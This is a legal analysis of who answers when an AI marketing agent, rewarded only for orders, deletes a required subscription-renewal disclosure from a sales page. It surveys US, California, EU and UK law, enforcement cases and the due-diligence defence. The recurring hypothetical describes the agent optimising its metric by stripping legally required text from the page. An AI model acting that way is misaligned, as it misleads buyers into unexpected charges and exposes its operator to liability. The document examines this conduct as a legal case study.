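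*FTC Warns* (2023), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the FTC on whether a company knows the risks of its product. The FTC says that a company whose product fails or yields biased results "can't just blame a third-party developer of the technology". Nor can the company escape responsibility by calling the technology a "black box" that it could not understand or did not know how to test. The law firm adds, in its own words rather than the FTC's, that "AI did it" is generally not an affirmative defence.

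In the fuller quotation published by The Fashion Law, the passage concerns the risks of "your AI product before putting it on the market". The merchant in the $39 example sells a subscription and only uses AI to edit the sales page, so the passage does not quite describe the merchant and fits the vendor at least as well. Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* reads it as covering products that a third party develops for the company marketing them. That extends the warning to a business that sells another firm's AI under its own name, but not clearly to one that uses AI to sell something else. The same reasoning applies easily enough to the merchant, since a buyer cares little whether the merchant or the vendor wrote the software, but applying it this way extends the post.

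The post is staff guidance and has little legal weight. It can show how some FTC lawyers thought about the question in 2023, but it creates no duty and binds no court. The FTC later removed it. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* reports that the agency's business blog no longer had any content published between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025, a period that includes the post. Unless the FTC has since restored it, readers have to rely on copies and quotations.

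The agency deleted more than 300 posts together, so the removal does not suggest that it changed its mind about this passage in particular. The removal also did not change the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. But a lawyer who cites the post today is citing advice that the agency removed from its website.

The settled case concerns Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that two outside vendors supplied the technology and operated it on Rite Aid's behalf and at its direction. The system compared customers' faces with a database of "persons of interest" and alerted employees when it found a match. It produced thousands of false matches. Staff once called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to someone employees had described as "a white lady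 with blonde hair".

According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, did not track false matches afterwards, and never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the technology. It should have asked, because the vendor expressly declined in the contract to promise that the product was accurate. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

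The merchant in the $39 example resembles Rite Aid in several ways. Rite Aid consulted its vendors and chose the score that triggered an alert, much as a merchant chooses an agent's goal and settings. It trained its security staff to add as many people as possible to the database, which is a bit like telling an agent only to maximise orders. If the merchant never asked the vendor what the agent does with legal wording, a regulator could make a similar complaint about that failure.

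But no court ruled on the autonomy defence in the Rite Aid case. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) reports that the FTC sued on 19 December 2023 and filed a stipulated order, which the parties had already agreed to, with its complaint. The FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly and of breaching a 2010 order about data security. It argued that the use was unfair because the company had failed to take reasonable measures, which is close to an accusation of carelessness. Rite Aid's employees also decided whether to approach a customer after an alert, whereas in the $39 example no person intervenes between the agent and the buyer.

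Buying the technology from a vendor did not protect Rite Aid from an FTC lawsuit, and the vendor's disclaimer became part of the evidence against the company. The case does not show that a careful company would have lost.

The FTC has continued to bring AI cases since the change of administration. DLA Piper (2026) describes a recent action against CMG and quotes the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was targeting "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". These cases concern what companies claimed about their AI products, so they do not test whether automation excuses a missing disclosure. In their statement of October 2026, the New York City agencies refused to accept reliance on an algorithm as an excuse for breaking the law. That statement fits the merchant's situation better than the FTC's post does.

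### The UK comparison with employees

The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 treats an AI agent's acts like an employee's, which contradicts the claim that a company is responsible only for what its people choose. Employers have long been responsible for things employees did at work that no manager chose. If a sales assistant leaves a compulsory fee out of a quoted price, the shop usually cannot excuse itself by showing that the owner was absent.

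The comparison with an employee is not exact. An employee can act for private reasons, such as stealing a customer's card details, and the employer then has some room to argue that the act was not part of the job. This argument has much less force when an agent deletes a sentence to gain orders, because the agent is pursuing the goal the merchant gave it. A buyer can also sue an employee but not the software, so if the merchant did not answer for the agent's acts, the buyer might have nobody left to pursue except the software's vendor, a company she has never dealt with.

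The CMA's guidance also covers agents supplied by third parties. It warns that a business may break the law if it does not take appropriate steps to train an agent, or if it uses somebody else's agent without checking that the supplier has taken those steps. A merchant cannot inspect a vendor's model in detail, but it can ask the vendor whether the agent recognises legal wording and test the agent on a copy of the sales page before letting it publish.

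The guidance is not entirely clear about how much these precautions affect liability. The CMA writes that a business will "ultimately" be responsible if its agent does something illegal, which suggests that taking care is no excuse. Yet its warning about training suggests that a business breaks the law by neglecting precautions. These statements can be consistent, since precautions make a breach less likely and may affect how the regulator responds. Whether precautions also provide a defence depends on the statute the merchant has breached.

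Some of the CMA's advice would not help the merchant in the $39 example without modification. The CMA recommends A/B testing (split testing) to evaluate an agent before deployment. But a split test that counted only orders led the agent to delete the sentence. The merchant would have to check separately whether each variant still contained the required text.

The advice on monitoring is more useful. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review AI-generated marketing regularly, especially public statements, and businesses to correct problems quickly if an agent's output could reach many people. In the $39 example, another 50,000 visitors saw the shorter page after the test ended. A reviewer who opened the page on the first day would have protected most of them. A merchant that had assigned nobody to review the page could hardly argue that it was careful because it didn't know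 about the deletion.

### California's ban on the defence

California has banned the autonomy defence by statute. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and the new section has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

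The definition of AI covers a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, at any level of autonomy. An optimising agent easily fits this definition because it uses visitor data to decide how to change a web page. A script that rotates three headlines in a fixed order probably does not, since it infers nothing. In the $39 example, the merchant used the agent and the vendor developed it, so the ban would apply to both. If a buyer sued an employee personally, the employee might also count as someone who used the agent.

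Legislators acted without knowing of any defendant who had used this defence successfully. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges this and describes the bill as proactive. Its one example of an attempt is *Moffatt*, for which it quotes a BBC article that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. That phrase was the tribunal's paraphrase of an argument that the airline, a foreign company, did not explain.

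The ban still has a purpose. A defendant might have developed the argument more skilfully than Air Canada did, and the bill's sponsors did not want to wait through years of litigation to find out. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that removing a defence might make plaintiffs more likely to sue and to win. If the defence never worked, removing it should change few outcomes, although defendants with one argument fewer may settle sooner.

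The section expressly preserves other arguments, including those about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on those three subjects. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

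Causation is probably the merchant's best argument against an individual buyer. The section does not stop the merchant from arguing that the deletion made no difference to her, and it could use the split test to show that about 2,400 of the 2,760 buyers, or 87%, would have ordered even if they had seen the renewal sentence. The buyer could reply with evidence about herself, such as an email complaining on the day of the first charge. She might also argue that her loss came from later monthly payments, which she would have avoided by cancelling in time if the page had warned her.

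Foreseeability is harder to separate from the banned defence. The merchant cannot argue that it escapes liability because the agent deleted the sentence autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable merchant would have expected the deletion. Both arguments rely on largely the same evidence, namely the agent's settings, its earlier behaviour and the absence of any instruction to delete legal text. A judge would have to admit this evidence on foreseeability but exclude it as support for the autonomy defence.

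In the $39 example, the foreseeability argument looks weak. The merchant let the agent change the page and rewarded it only for orders, and vendors describe removing parts of a page that put visitors off. The argument would be stronger if the vendor had promised that the agent could not touch legal wording and the merchant had tested that promise. Even then, it would not help the merchant if the buyer's claim did not depend on foreseeability, as may happen under a statute that does not require fault.

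Comparative fault means dividing responsibility among those who contributed to the harm. The section lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The merchant can point to a vendor that shipped the product without a lock, and the vendor can point to a merchant that ignored a warning in the manual. Neither should be able to assign a share of the fault to the software, since that would reintroduce the banned defence, though the section does not state this explicitly.

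Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* advises companies that deploy AI to investigate their vendors, document how they use the systems and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts. This is sensible because records of who controlled which setting will matter more once defendants can no longer blame the agent. However, those records may also show that the merchant left the required text unlocked.

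The ban refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a buyer's lawsuit well. It is less certain how a court would apply these words when a public authority sues for a penalty without having suffered a loss. The section also does not apply directly in other states or abroad. A merchant in Texas that sells to a customer in London could still raise the autonomy defence before an English court, though it would have to answer the CMA's comparison with employees.

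No court ruling on section 1714.46 was known by late 2026, when the law was less than a year old. It is still unclear how judges will separate the banned argument from evidence about foreseeability.

Federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is also unsettled. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) refers to a White House order of December 2025 whose stated aim is to eliminate state laws that obstruct national AI policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Overriding one ordinarily requires a valid federal law or regulation, and a court would decide any dispute about the conflict. The FTC's draft policy statement of July 2026, the main subject of BCLP's article, concerns companies that suppress the accuracy of AI output and has little bearing on a defendant's arguments in a civil trial. If section 1714.46 were pre-empted, a merchant in California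 could raise the autonomy defence again, but a court would still have to accept it.

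## Breach without fault, and what the merchant then owes

Most disclosure laws leave a merchant little room to argue that the agent acted on its own, because the enforcing authority doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. It must show that the required text was missing and, under some statutes, that the omission was likely to affect buyers' decisions. The remedies vary much more than the proof required, from an order to restore the text to a refund of everything buyers paid.

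In the $39 example, if none of the 2,760 buyers cancels during the free trial, the first monthly charge brings in 2,760 × $39 = $107,640. Only about 360 of those orders, worth $14,040, resulted from the deletion. A merchant that has to refund everyone therefore pays back more than seven times what it gained from the deletion that month, plus another $107,640 for each further month in which it charges all of them.

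### The FTC Act and ROSCA

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive, but it must show that the omission was material. Mufarrige (2026) described the test in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, giving his own views while heading the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection. A failure to disclose breaks the law only if it misleads consumers, acting reasonably, about something that affects their choices or conduct. He contrasted how a car's engine works, which buyers do not need to know, with the car's full price, which he called "plainly material to most consumers".

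A recurring charge of $39 easily meets this test. The merchant's own split test is further evidence that the deleted sentence mattered, because orders rose by 15% without it, which led the agent to keep the deletion. The FTC would hardly need that evidence, since it presumes that information about cost is material, so a merchant would gain little by replying that the rise might be due to chance.

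A merchant that breaches section 5 for the first time may face little more than an order to stop. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its main route to federal court to obtain refunds for consumers. Its other routes are slower or have extra conditions.

ROSCA, the federal law on online subscriptions, makes the merchant's position considerably worse. Violating it counts as violating an FTC trade rule, so the FTC can ask a court for refunds. The FTC can also seek civil penalties if it proves that the merchant had a degree of knowledge.

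Liability can depend on where on the site the text is missing, because ROSCA only requires disclosure before the seller obtains billing information. If the checkout page clearly states "$39 a month until you cancel" above the card fields, the merchant may have complied even though the agent removed the sentence from the sales page. The merchant loses this protection if it also lets the agent edit the checkout page.

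The FTC's January 2025 inflation adjustment set the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each of the 2,760 charges as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $146.5 million, or 1,361 times the first month's revenue. A court is unlikely to impose anything close to that on this merchant. Under the statute, judges must consider the company's culpability, its history, its ability to pay and the effect on its business.

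Settlements give a better idea of the likely scale. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription. According to Mufarrige, more than $1.5 billion was for consumers, and the remaining $1 billion was a civil penalty. The FTC estimated that the conduct affected 35 million people, so the penalty came to about $29 per person. At that rate, the merchant in the example would pay a penalty of about $79,000 on top of refunds. The comparison is rough, because the FTC accused Amazon of designing its sign-up and cancellation pages to trap customers, and a company that large can negotiate in ways a small merchant cannot.

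Instacart's case is closer to the example. The grocery delivery company agreed in December 2025 to pay $60 million in refunds. As Mufarrige recounts, the FTC alleged that Instacart enrolled people in its paid membership without first clearly disclosing the terms, and made false claims about free delivery and satisfaction guarantees. Other companies that settled subscription cases in 2025 include the cash advance company Cleo AI ($17 million), the dating company Match Group ($14 million) and the education company Chegg ($7.5 million). All four amounts are settlements, so they don't establish what a court would have awarded.

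A contested case may provide better guidance. The FTC is suing Uber, alleging that it charged people $10 a month or $96 a year for a subscription they had not agreed to, using the card they had saved to pay for rides. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined an amended complaint that seeks civil penalties.

The federal rules may also change. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader rule on subscriptions because of a flaw in the agency's procedure. In March 2026 the agency began a new rulemaking and asked the public whether it should adopt another rule. Until it does, ROSCA remains the main federal law governing the deleted sentence.

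### California's gift rule and Proposition 65

Under California's automatic-renewal law, if a business sends goods under a renewing plan without first obtaining the required affirmative consent, the goods are an "unconditional gift" (Business and Professions Code, section 17603). The consumer can keep them and owes nothing, including for shipping. The section does not mention the seller's intent. The consent must be to an agreement that includes clear and conspicuous renewal terms, so a buyer who never saw those terms has probably not given it.

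Suppose the $39 subscription is a monthly box of coffee that costs the merchant $15 to supply, and all 2,760 buyers live in California. For the first paid month, the merchant would lose its right to $107,640 and could not demand the return of boxes that cost it $41,400. If it sold access to software, the rule might not apply, because the section refers to "goods, wares, merchandise, or products". Its wording about shipping suggests that the legislature meant physical goods, and buyers cannot send software back, though a buyer could still argue that software is a product.

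Public prosecutors in California can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Counting one violation per buyer gives a theoretical maximum of $6.9 million, but judges have wide discretion to set a lower amount. The renewal law protects businesses that complied in good faith from civil remedies.

Proposition 65, a 1986 California law, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. The regulations place most of the duty on manufacturers and their suppliers. A retailer becomes responsible only in certain circumstances, such as when it has "covered, obscured or altered" a warning label attached to the product. Responsibility under that clause does not depend on the retailer's reason for doing so.

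The clause refers to a label on the product, which an agent leaves alone when it deletes a warning from a product page. A neighbouring clause fits better. It also makes a retailer responsible if it received a notice and warning materials from the supplier and then sold the product without conspicuously displaying the warning. For instance, if a merchant correctly posts a web warning supplied by the maker of a leather bag and the agent later removes it, responsibility for the missing warning can move from the maker to the merchant.

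The penalty under Proposition 65 is up to $2,500 per day for each violation. A warning that is missing for 30 days could cost the merchant up to $75,000 if a court counted one continuing violation, and much more if it counted every sale as a violation. The law is less strict than the regulation alone suggests, because the statute prohibits exposing people "knowingly and intentionally", and the merchant could dispute what it knew.

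### One wrong digit in Hungary

In the European Union, the broadest rule on missing information is Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under Article 7(1), reproduced in *Unfair Commercial Practices*, a practice is misleading if it omits material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision and the omission is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That paragraph does not mention the seller's intention or care.

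The leading authority on unintended errors is *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13), a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Mr Szabó, a Hungarian cable television customer, wanted to end his subscription on the last day he had paid for, so he asked the provider, UPC, which period his invoice covered. UPC told him it ran to 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. Someone had apparently typed a "2" instead of a "1". Mr Szabó cancelled from the wrong date, and UPC asked him for another 5,243 forints. He complained to the consumer authority, which fined UPC 25,000 forints.

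A court in Budapest cancelled the fine because UPC had not meant to mislead anyone, a single clerical error affecting one customer was not a "practice", and Mr Szabó could have found the correct date elsewhere. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that one error affecting one consumer was enough to count as a practice, that it was "entirely irrelevant" that the error was allegedly unintentional, and that it did not matter that the extra cost was small or that the customer could have checked. It also held that once a practice meets all the conditions for a misleading action, an authority does not need to show separately that the company fell below the standard of professional diligence.

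A merchant whose agent deleted the renewal sentence would probably make the same arguments, that nobody intended the deletion and that the full terms were still available behind a link. Neither argument prevents a breach under the reasoning in *UPC*.

But UPC gave its customer false information, which falls under Article 6, so the judgment does not decide a case like this one, where the merchant left information out and Article 7 applies. Its reasoning should mostly apply to omissions too, because the directive's definition of a commercial practice includes them, and Article 11 lets courts order a company to stop any unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or loss.

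The merchant's better argument is that the deletion did not change the average consumer's decision, since its split test suggests that 87% of buyers would have ordered anyway. Under the directive, however, the question is what the omission was likely to cause, and the initial order is not the only decision that counts. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that even a decision to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision. Keeping a free trial past the date of the first charge is surely one too, and many buyers who would have ordered with full information might still have cancelled in time.

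The directive also helps an authority prove materiality, because under Article 7(5) information that EU law requires in advertising or marketing automatically counts as material. This rule does not cover a sentence that only national law requires.

Lack of intent matters when an authority sets the penalty. The CJEU allowed national authorities to consider how often the practice occurred, whether it was deliberate and how much harm it caused. The merchant in the example could argue that it had not intended the breach, though the authority would reply that 2,760 people had ordered from the defective page.

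Each member state sets its own fines. Since 2022, in coordinated cases that affect consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. For a merchant with €5 million of turnover there, the maximum would be at least €200,000. The penalty for a single mistake can be far lower, as UPC's fine was worth less than €100 at the time.

### Germany's rule on staff and contractors

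German law addresses the merchant's argument that someone else made the change. Under section 8(2) of the Act against Unfair Competition (UWG), if an employee or contractor commits a breach within a business, claimants can also demand that the owner stop the breach and remove its effects. Having chosen and supervised the person carefully is no defence. Competitors and consumer associations can bring such claims, so a rival that loses customers to the shortened page may sue before any regulator notices.

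The section refers to people, and an optimising agent is neither an employee nor a contractor. This probably makes little difference in the $39 example, because an employee set the agent up and a court could treat the resulting page as that employee's breach or as the merchant's own. If the vendor's staff configured the agent under a contract with the merchant, they might count as contractors.

A court can order a merchant to stop and remove a breach without proof of fault, but a competitor that wants damages under section 9 still has to prove intent or negligence. A German merchant could therefore have to restore the sentence within days and still have a real chance of defeating the damages claim.

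### When EU consumers owe nothing

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 provides a harsher remedy when a different text is missing, the notice of the right to withdraw. A consumer who buys a service online normally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, and the trader must explain this right before the consumer is bound by the contract. If the trader does not, the consumer has another 12 months to withdraw and pays nothing for services supplied during the withdrawal period.

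The CJEU's *DC (Retractation après l'execution du contrat)* (2023), case C-97/22, shows how far this goes. In October 2020 a German homeowner, HJ, orally hired a company to renovate the electrical installations in his house. The company did not tell him about his right to withdraw. It finished the work and invoiced him in December, but HJ did not pay. The company then transferred its claim to DC, and HJ withdrew from the contract in March 2021.

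DC argued that losing the whole price was a disproportionate penalty for failing to give a notice. The German court that referred the case also asked whether HJ would be unjustly enriched if he kept the new wiring for free. The Court of Justice rejected both objections. HJ owed nothing, and the business had to bear the cost of the work. The Court left DC free to seek compensation from the company that had failed to inform HJ, if national law allowed it. A merchant might have a similar claim against its vendor, but that would not reduce what the merchant owed the consumer.

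HJ agreed to the contract away from the company's premises, and the Court relied partly on the pressure or surprise that consumers may face there. A person reading a website at home is under less pressure. Still, the provisions on the missing notice and the longer withdrawal period also cover online sales, and the Court applied what it called their clear wording.

Suppose the merchant sells the subscription as a service in the EU for €39 a month, with a one-month free trial, and the agent deletes the notice about the right to withdraw. Buyers then have 12 months and 14 days to withdraw, during which they would pay about 12 monthly charges. If all 2,760 buyers withdrew just before the deadline, the merchant would have to refund 12 × €107,640 = €1,291,680 and would receive nothing for a year of service. This is a theoretical maximum, because most people will never learn that they have the right.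 If 5% of the buyers withdrew at that point, the refunds would total €64,584.

Deleting only the renewal sentence creates a smaller but more certain problem. According to Agence Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-565/22 that a consumer whose subscription begins with a free trial has one right to withdraw, at the start, unless the trader did not sufficiently inform them of the total cost. A buyer who never saw "Renews at $39 a month until you cancel" appears to fall within that exception and could withdraw again when the paid period begins.

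This second right lasts at least 14 days. It might last much longer, because a merchant that did not know about the right will not have told buyers about it, but the judgment as reported does not settle this.

The agent may also change the order button. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of online order* describes a tenant who hired an online service to recover overpaid rent. The service charged a third of whatever it recovered, and the tenant's landlords objected that the service's order button lacked the words "order with obligation to pay" or similar wording. The Court ruled that the trader must tell the consumer about an obligation to pay before the order, even if the obligation depends on a later event.

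Under Article 8(2) of the directive, a consumer is not bound by an order if the trader breaks this rule. The ruling seems to cover a free trial that becomes a paid plan, since the buyer has to pay unless she cancels. A common experiment, such as changing a button to "Start Free Trial", could therefore make every resulting order unenforceable in the EU, even if the renewal sentence stays beside the button. The merchant would then have no right to the €107,640 it collected on 2,760 orders in the first paid month.

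### The UK's list of compulsory information

The UK has the strictest general rule of the three systems. It applies to an "invitation to purchase", roughly a page or advertisement that gives a product's features and price so that a consumer can decide whether to buy. Section 230 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists information that such an invitation must contain, including the product's main characteristics and total price. Under the text in Better Regulation's *Omission of material information from invitation to purchase* (2024), a page omits material information if it leaves out any listed item that is not already apparent from the context.

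An authority does not have to show that the omission affected anyone. The CMA's December 2024 *Draft guidance* places such omissions among the practices the Act bans regardless of their effect on the average consumer's decisions. The regulator's later guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, describes section 230 as a ban on omitting any information that an invitation to purchase must contain. The argument that 87% of buyers would have ordered anyway is therefore irrelevant to whether the merchant broke this rule.

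If the agent removed every price from the page, the merchant could argue that the page was no longer an invitation to purchase and that the list therefore did not apply. The argument is weak, because an offer of a free trial still tells the consumer that the price today is zero and invites an order.

Even if the argument succeeded, the merchant could still breach the Act's separate rule against misleading omissions, which covers information that the trader must give under any other enactment, according to the text published by Better Regulation. This rule applies only if the omission is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, so the merchant's sales data would become relevant again.

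It also would not help the merchant that the agent arrived at the deletion through testing. *Agentic AI*, the law firm TLT's commentary on the CMA's March 2026 guidance, predicts that the regulator will object to an agent that misleads consumers, whether the behaviour comes from "code, prompts or optimisation logic".

The CMA has been able to fine companies without going to court since April 2025. Legal 500's *New CMA Fines For Consumer Law Breaches* (2026) gives the maximum as £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 10% figure applies only to businesses with turnover above £3 million, so a merchant with annual turnover of £2 million could in theory be fined up to £300,000, or 15% of its turnover.

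The regulator has used this power often. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, writing as the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, reported that since April 2026 it had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. Three of the settlements, covering four businesses, concerned compulsory charges that customers did not see early enough:

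| Business | Fine | Refunds ordered | Fine as a multiple of refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | £4.2 million | about £760,000 | 5.5 |
| StubHub UK | £889,200 | about £590,000 | 1.5 |
| Gold's Gym | £45,000 | £9,220 | 4.9 |

The driving school figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026), and the StubHub figures from TLT's *DMCCA penalty #3*. StubHub's fine would have been about £1,482,000 without a 40% discount for admitting the breach and settling early.

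Gold's Gym is the case closest in size to the example. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026), the gym introduced a compulsory joining fee late in sign-up and presented it unclearly. The CMA treated this as an omission of material information. The gym refunded 726 people either £50 or £10, depending on their membership. The fine came to about £62 per affected customer after a 40% discount.

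If the merchant in the example charged £39 and had to refund the first month in full, it would owe its 2,760 buyers £107,640. The lowest and highest multiples in the table would then give fines of about £162,000 and £595,000, although a merchant with turnover below £3 million could not be fined more than £300,000. The CMA does not calculate fines as multiples of refunds, so this range is only a guide to scale. It suggests that a small merchant could come much closer to the theoretical maximum in the UK than in the US.

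All seven of these cases ended in settlements, and a company that settles agrees not to appeal. The eighth investigation from the same group, into the ticket site viagogo, could produce the first contested decision. On 19 November, the CMA (2026) announced a provisional finding that viagogo failed to show consumers the total price at the start.

New UK subscription rules will add duties that fit the $39 example more closely. The government laid the draft *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) before Parliament in October, and they still needed its approval when published. They would take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply only to contracts made from then on. Traders will have to give key information before the contract and send a reminder when a free trial is about to end, according to Legal 500's *U.K.’s Subscription Contract Rules Take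 Effect On January 1, 2027* (2026).

Such a reminder would limit the harm in the example because it usually arrives by email, which an agent that edits web pages does not control. Buyers would learn about the £39 before they paid it, but the merchant would still have broken the duty to inform them before they signed up. Consumers will also get a longer cooling-off period if the merchant leaves out the required information about cancellation, and a right to cancel if the merchant breaks certain terms that the Act adds to every subscription contract. Those who cancel during a cooling-off period may receive only a proportionate refund, depending on what the merchant has already supplied.

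The government refused to give businesses a grace period, according to TLT's *DMCCA Subscriptions Regime* (2026). The CMA has said it will focus at first on helping businesses comply, but it may act immediately against egregious breaches of rules that are already well understood. A merchant whose agent deleted the renewal terms in January could probably expect some patience if it restored them quickly and refunded its customers.

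### What an individual buyer still has to prove

Liability without proof of fault mainly helps public authorities. A buyer who sues for damages usually has to show that the missing text caused her a loss, and in some legal systems she has no claim of her own under the statute the merchant broke.

In the US, a consumer cannot sue under section 5 or ROSCA, so she has to rely on state law, which often requires more. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the violation. If she claims that the page misled her, she normally also has to show that she relied on it. A buyer who had used the free trial before and knew that it renewed would struggle to show reliance, although her $39 counts as lost money.

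If a court accepted only the claims of people who would not have ordered had they seen the sentence, the merchant's exposure for the first month would fall from $107,640 to about $14,040. Each buyer would still have to show that she was one of those 360 people.

A 2019 amendment to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. Each state can set conditions for these remedies, so a buyer may have to prove negligence in Germany but not in another member state.

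The UK's Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 let consumers undo a contract or claim a discount after a misleading action or an aggressive practice, but not after a misleading omission. The 2024 Act replaced most of those regulations but kept the redress rules for the time being, and it gave ministers the power to write new rules on private redress. Under the old redress rules, a buyer would have to argue that the words "free trial" were misleading without the deleted sentence, or use another right such as cancellation.

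An EU buyer who uses her right to withdraw does not have to prove reliance, causation or loss. If she did not receive the withdrawal notice, she can get her money back even if she understood the price, wanted the subscription and used it every day. However, she has to know about the right and tell the merchant that she is withdrawing.

A regulator can order a merchant to refund customers who never file a claim. The CMA announced that StubHub UK had to contact its customers and refund their cards automatically, with an average payment of about £10 per transaction. Few people would sue for £10, or for $39, so the merchant's largest refund bill would probably come from a regulator's order covering all 2,760 buyers.

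## Where care or knowledge still matters

A merchant that took precautions before its agent deleted the required sentence can avoid some of these penalties, and a few others apply only if the merchant knew enough about the breach. These exceptions are fairly narrow. Most protect the merchant in only one kind of proceeding, and all depend on what its people did before and after the deletion.

### The mispriced washing powder

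A due-diligence defence protects a defendant who took all reasonable precautions against a breach. The leading UK case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

In September 1969 a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised giant packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d, a shilling below the usual price. One evening an assistant, Miss Rogers, noticed that the specially marked packets had run out. She filled the shelf with ordinary ones and did not tell the store manager, Mr Clement. The next morning a pensioner, Mr Coane, found only packets at 3s 11d, paid the full price and complained to an inspector. Clement had not checked the shelf that day, although he had written "All special offers O.K." in the store's record book.

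Under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, the prosecutor did not have to prove that Tesco meant to mislead anyone, and magistrates fined the company £25. But section 24 gave Tesco a defence if it could prove that the offence was due to a cause such as an accident or "the act or default of another person", and that Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

The magistrates accepted that Tesco had taken proper precautions but thought that its manager could not be "another person". On the first appeal, the Divisional Court held that he could be "another person", but that Tesco had delegated its duty of diligence to him and was therefore responsible for his carelessness.

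The House of Lords rejected the delegation theory and allowed Tesco's appeal. In criminal law, the people who act as the company are normally its board, its managing director and perhaps other senior officers. Clement ran one of several hundred stores, with three layers of supervisors between him and the board. Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine". His lapse therefore counted as that of another person rather than the company.

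The defence also required Tesco to show that it had been diligent itself. It had chosen Clement carefully, sent him on a six-day management course and a half-day course about the Act, and given him detailed written instructions. A branch inspector, who looked after only six to eight stores, visited every week. Lord Reid warned magistrates not to accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" as due diligence.

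Mr Fletcher-Cooke criticised the result in the Commons in May 1971. According to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, he complained that nobody had expected a large firm to escape by blaming one of its managers. The minister, Mr Ridley, declined to change the law. A month later, Lord Drumalbyn told the Lords that both sides had accepted this possibility when they debated the legislation (Hansard, 1971).

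Lord Reid argued that convicting a company that has already done all it can will not make it do more. That is right, but the argument depends on a court being able to tell a working system from one that exists mainly on paper. An agent's settings page could make this harder, because a switch labelled "protect legal text" looks like a precaution whether or not it works.

### Whether software can be "another person"

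Parliament has kept the defence largely unchanged. Under section 238 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in force since April 2025, a defendant must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. It must also prove that the offence was due to one of these causes:

- the act or omission of another person
- reliance on information from another person
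- a mistake or accident
- another cause beyond its control.

An optimising agent cannot be "another person", because software is not a person in UK law. The rest of the Act fits this reading, because it sets out two steps that make no sense for a program. A defendant who blames another person must ordinarily give the prosecutor any information it has about that person's identity, at least seven clear days before the hearing. The other person can then be convicted of the offence.

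The merchant in the $39 example could instead blame the employee who left the renewal sentence unlocked. This defence works best in a large company with a chain of supervision like Tesco's. If the owner set up the agent herself, the company has nobody else to blame. Lord Reid also said that a board may give someone full discretion over part of the business, and that this person then acts as the company in that area. A head of e-commerce who answers to nobody about the website could be such a person, though a marketing assistant who follows instructions probably would not be.

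Blaming the vendor is easier if the merchant locked the sentence and the lock failed. The 1968 Act used the word "default", which Lord Diplock explained in the Tesco case meant a failure to perform a legal duty, unlike the neutral word "omission". The 2024 Act uses "omission", so the merchant may be able to blame the vendor's failure to test its lock without proving that the vendor had a duty to test it. If the vendor promised in its manual that the agent could not edit locked text, the merchant could also claim to have relied on information from another person.

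A merchant that does not blame anyone else can argue that the deletion was a mistake or an accident, and it does not have to give notice. Lord Diplock said that the causes in the 1968 Act all involved an offence that happened without the defendant's "knowledge or acquiescence". A deletion that no one noticed meets that description. The prosecutor would reply that the merchant had set the agent up to keep whichever page brought in more orders, and the agent did so. A court might still accept that the employee made a mistake when choosing the settings. The phrase "another cause beyond its control" fits poorly, because the merchant could have restricted the software or switched it off.

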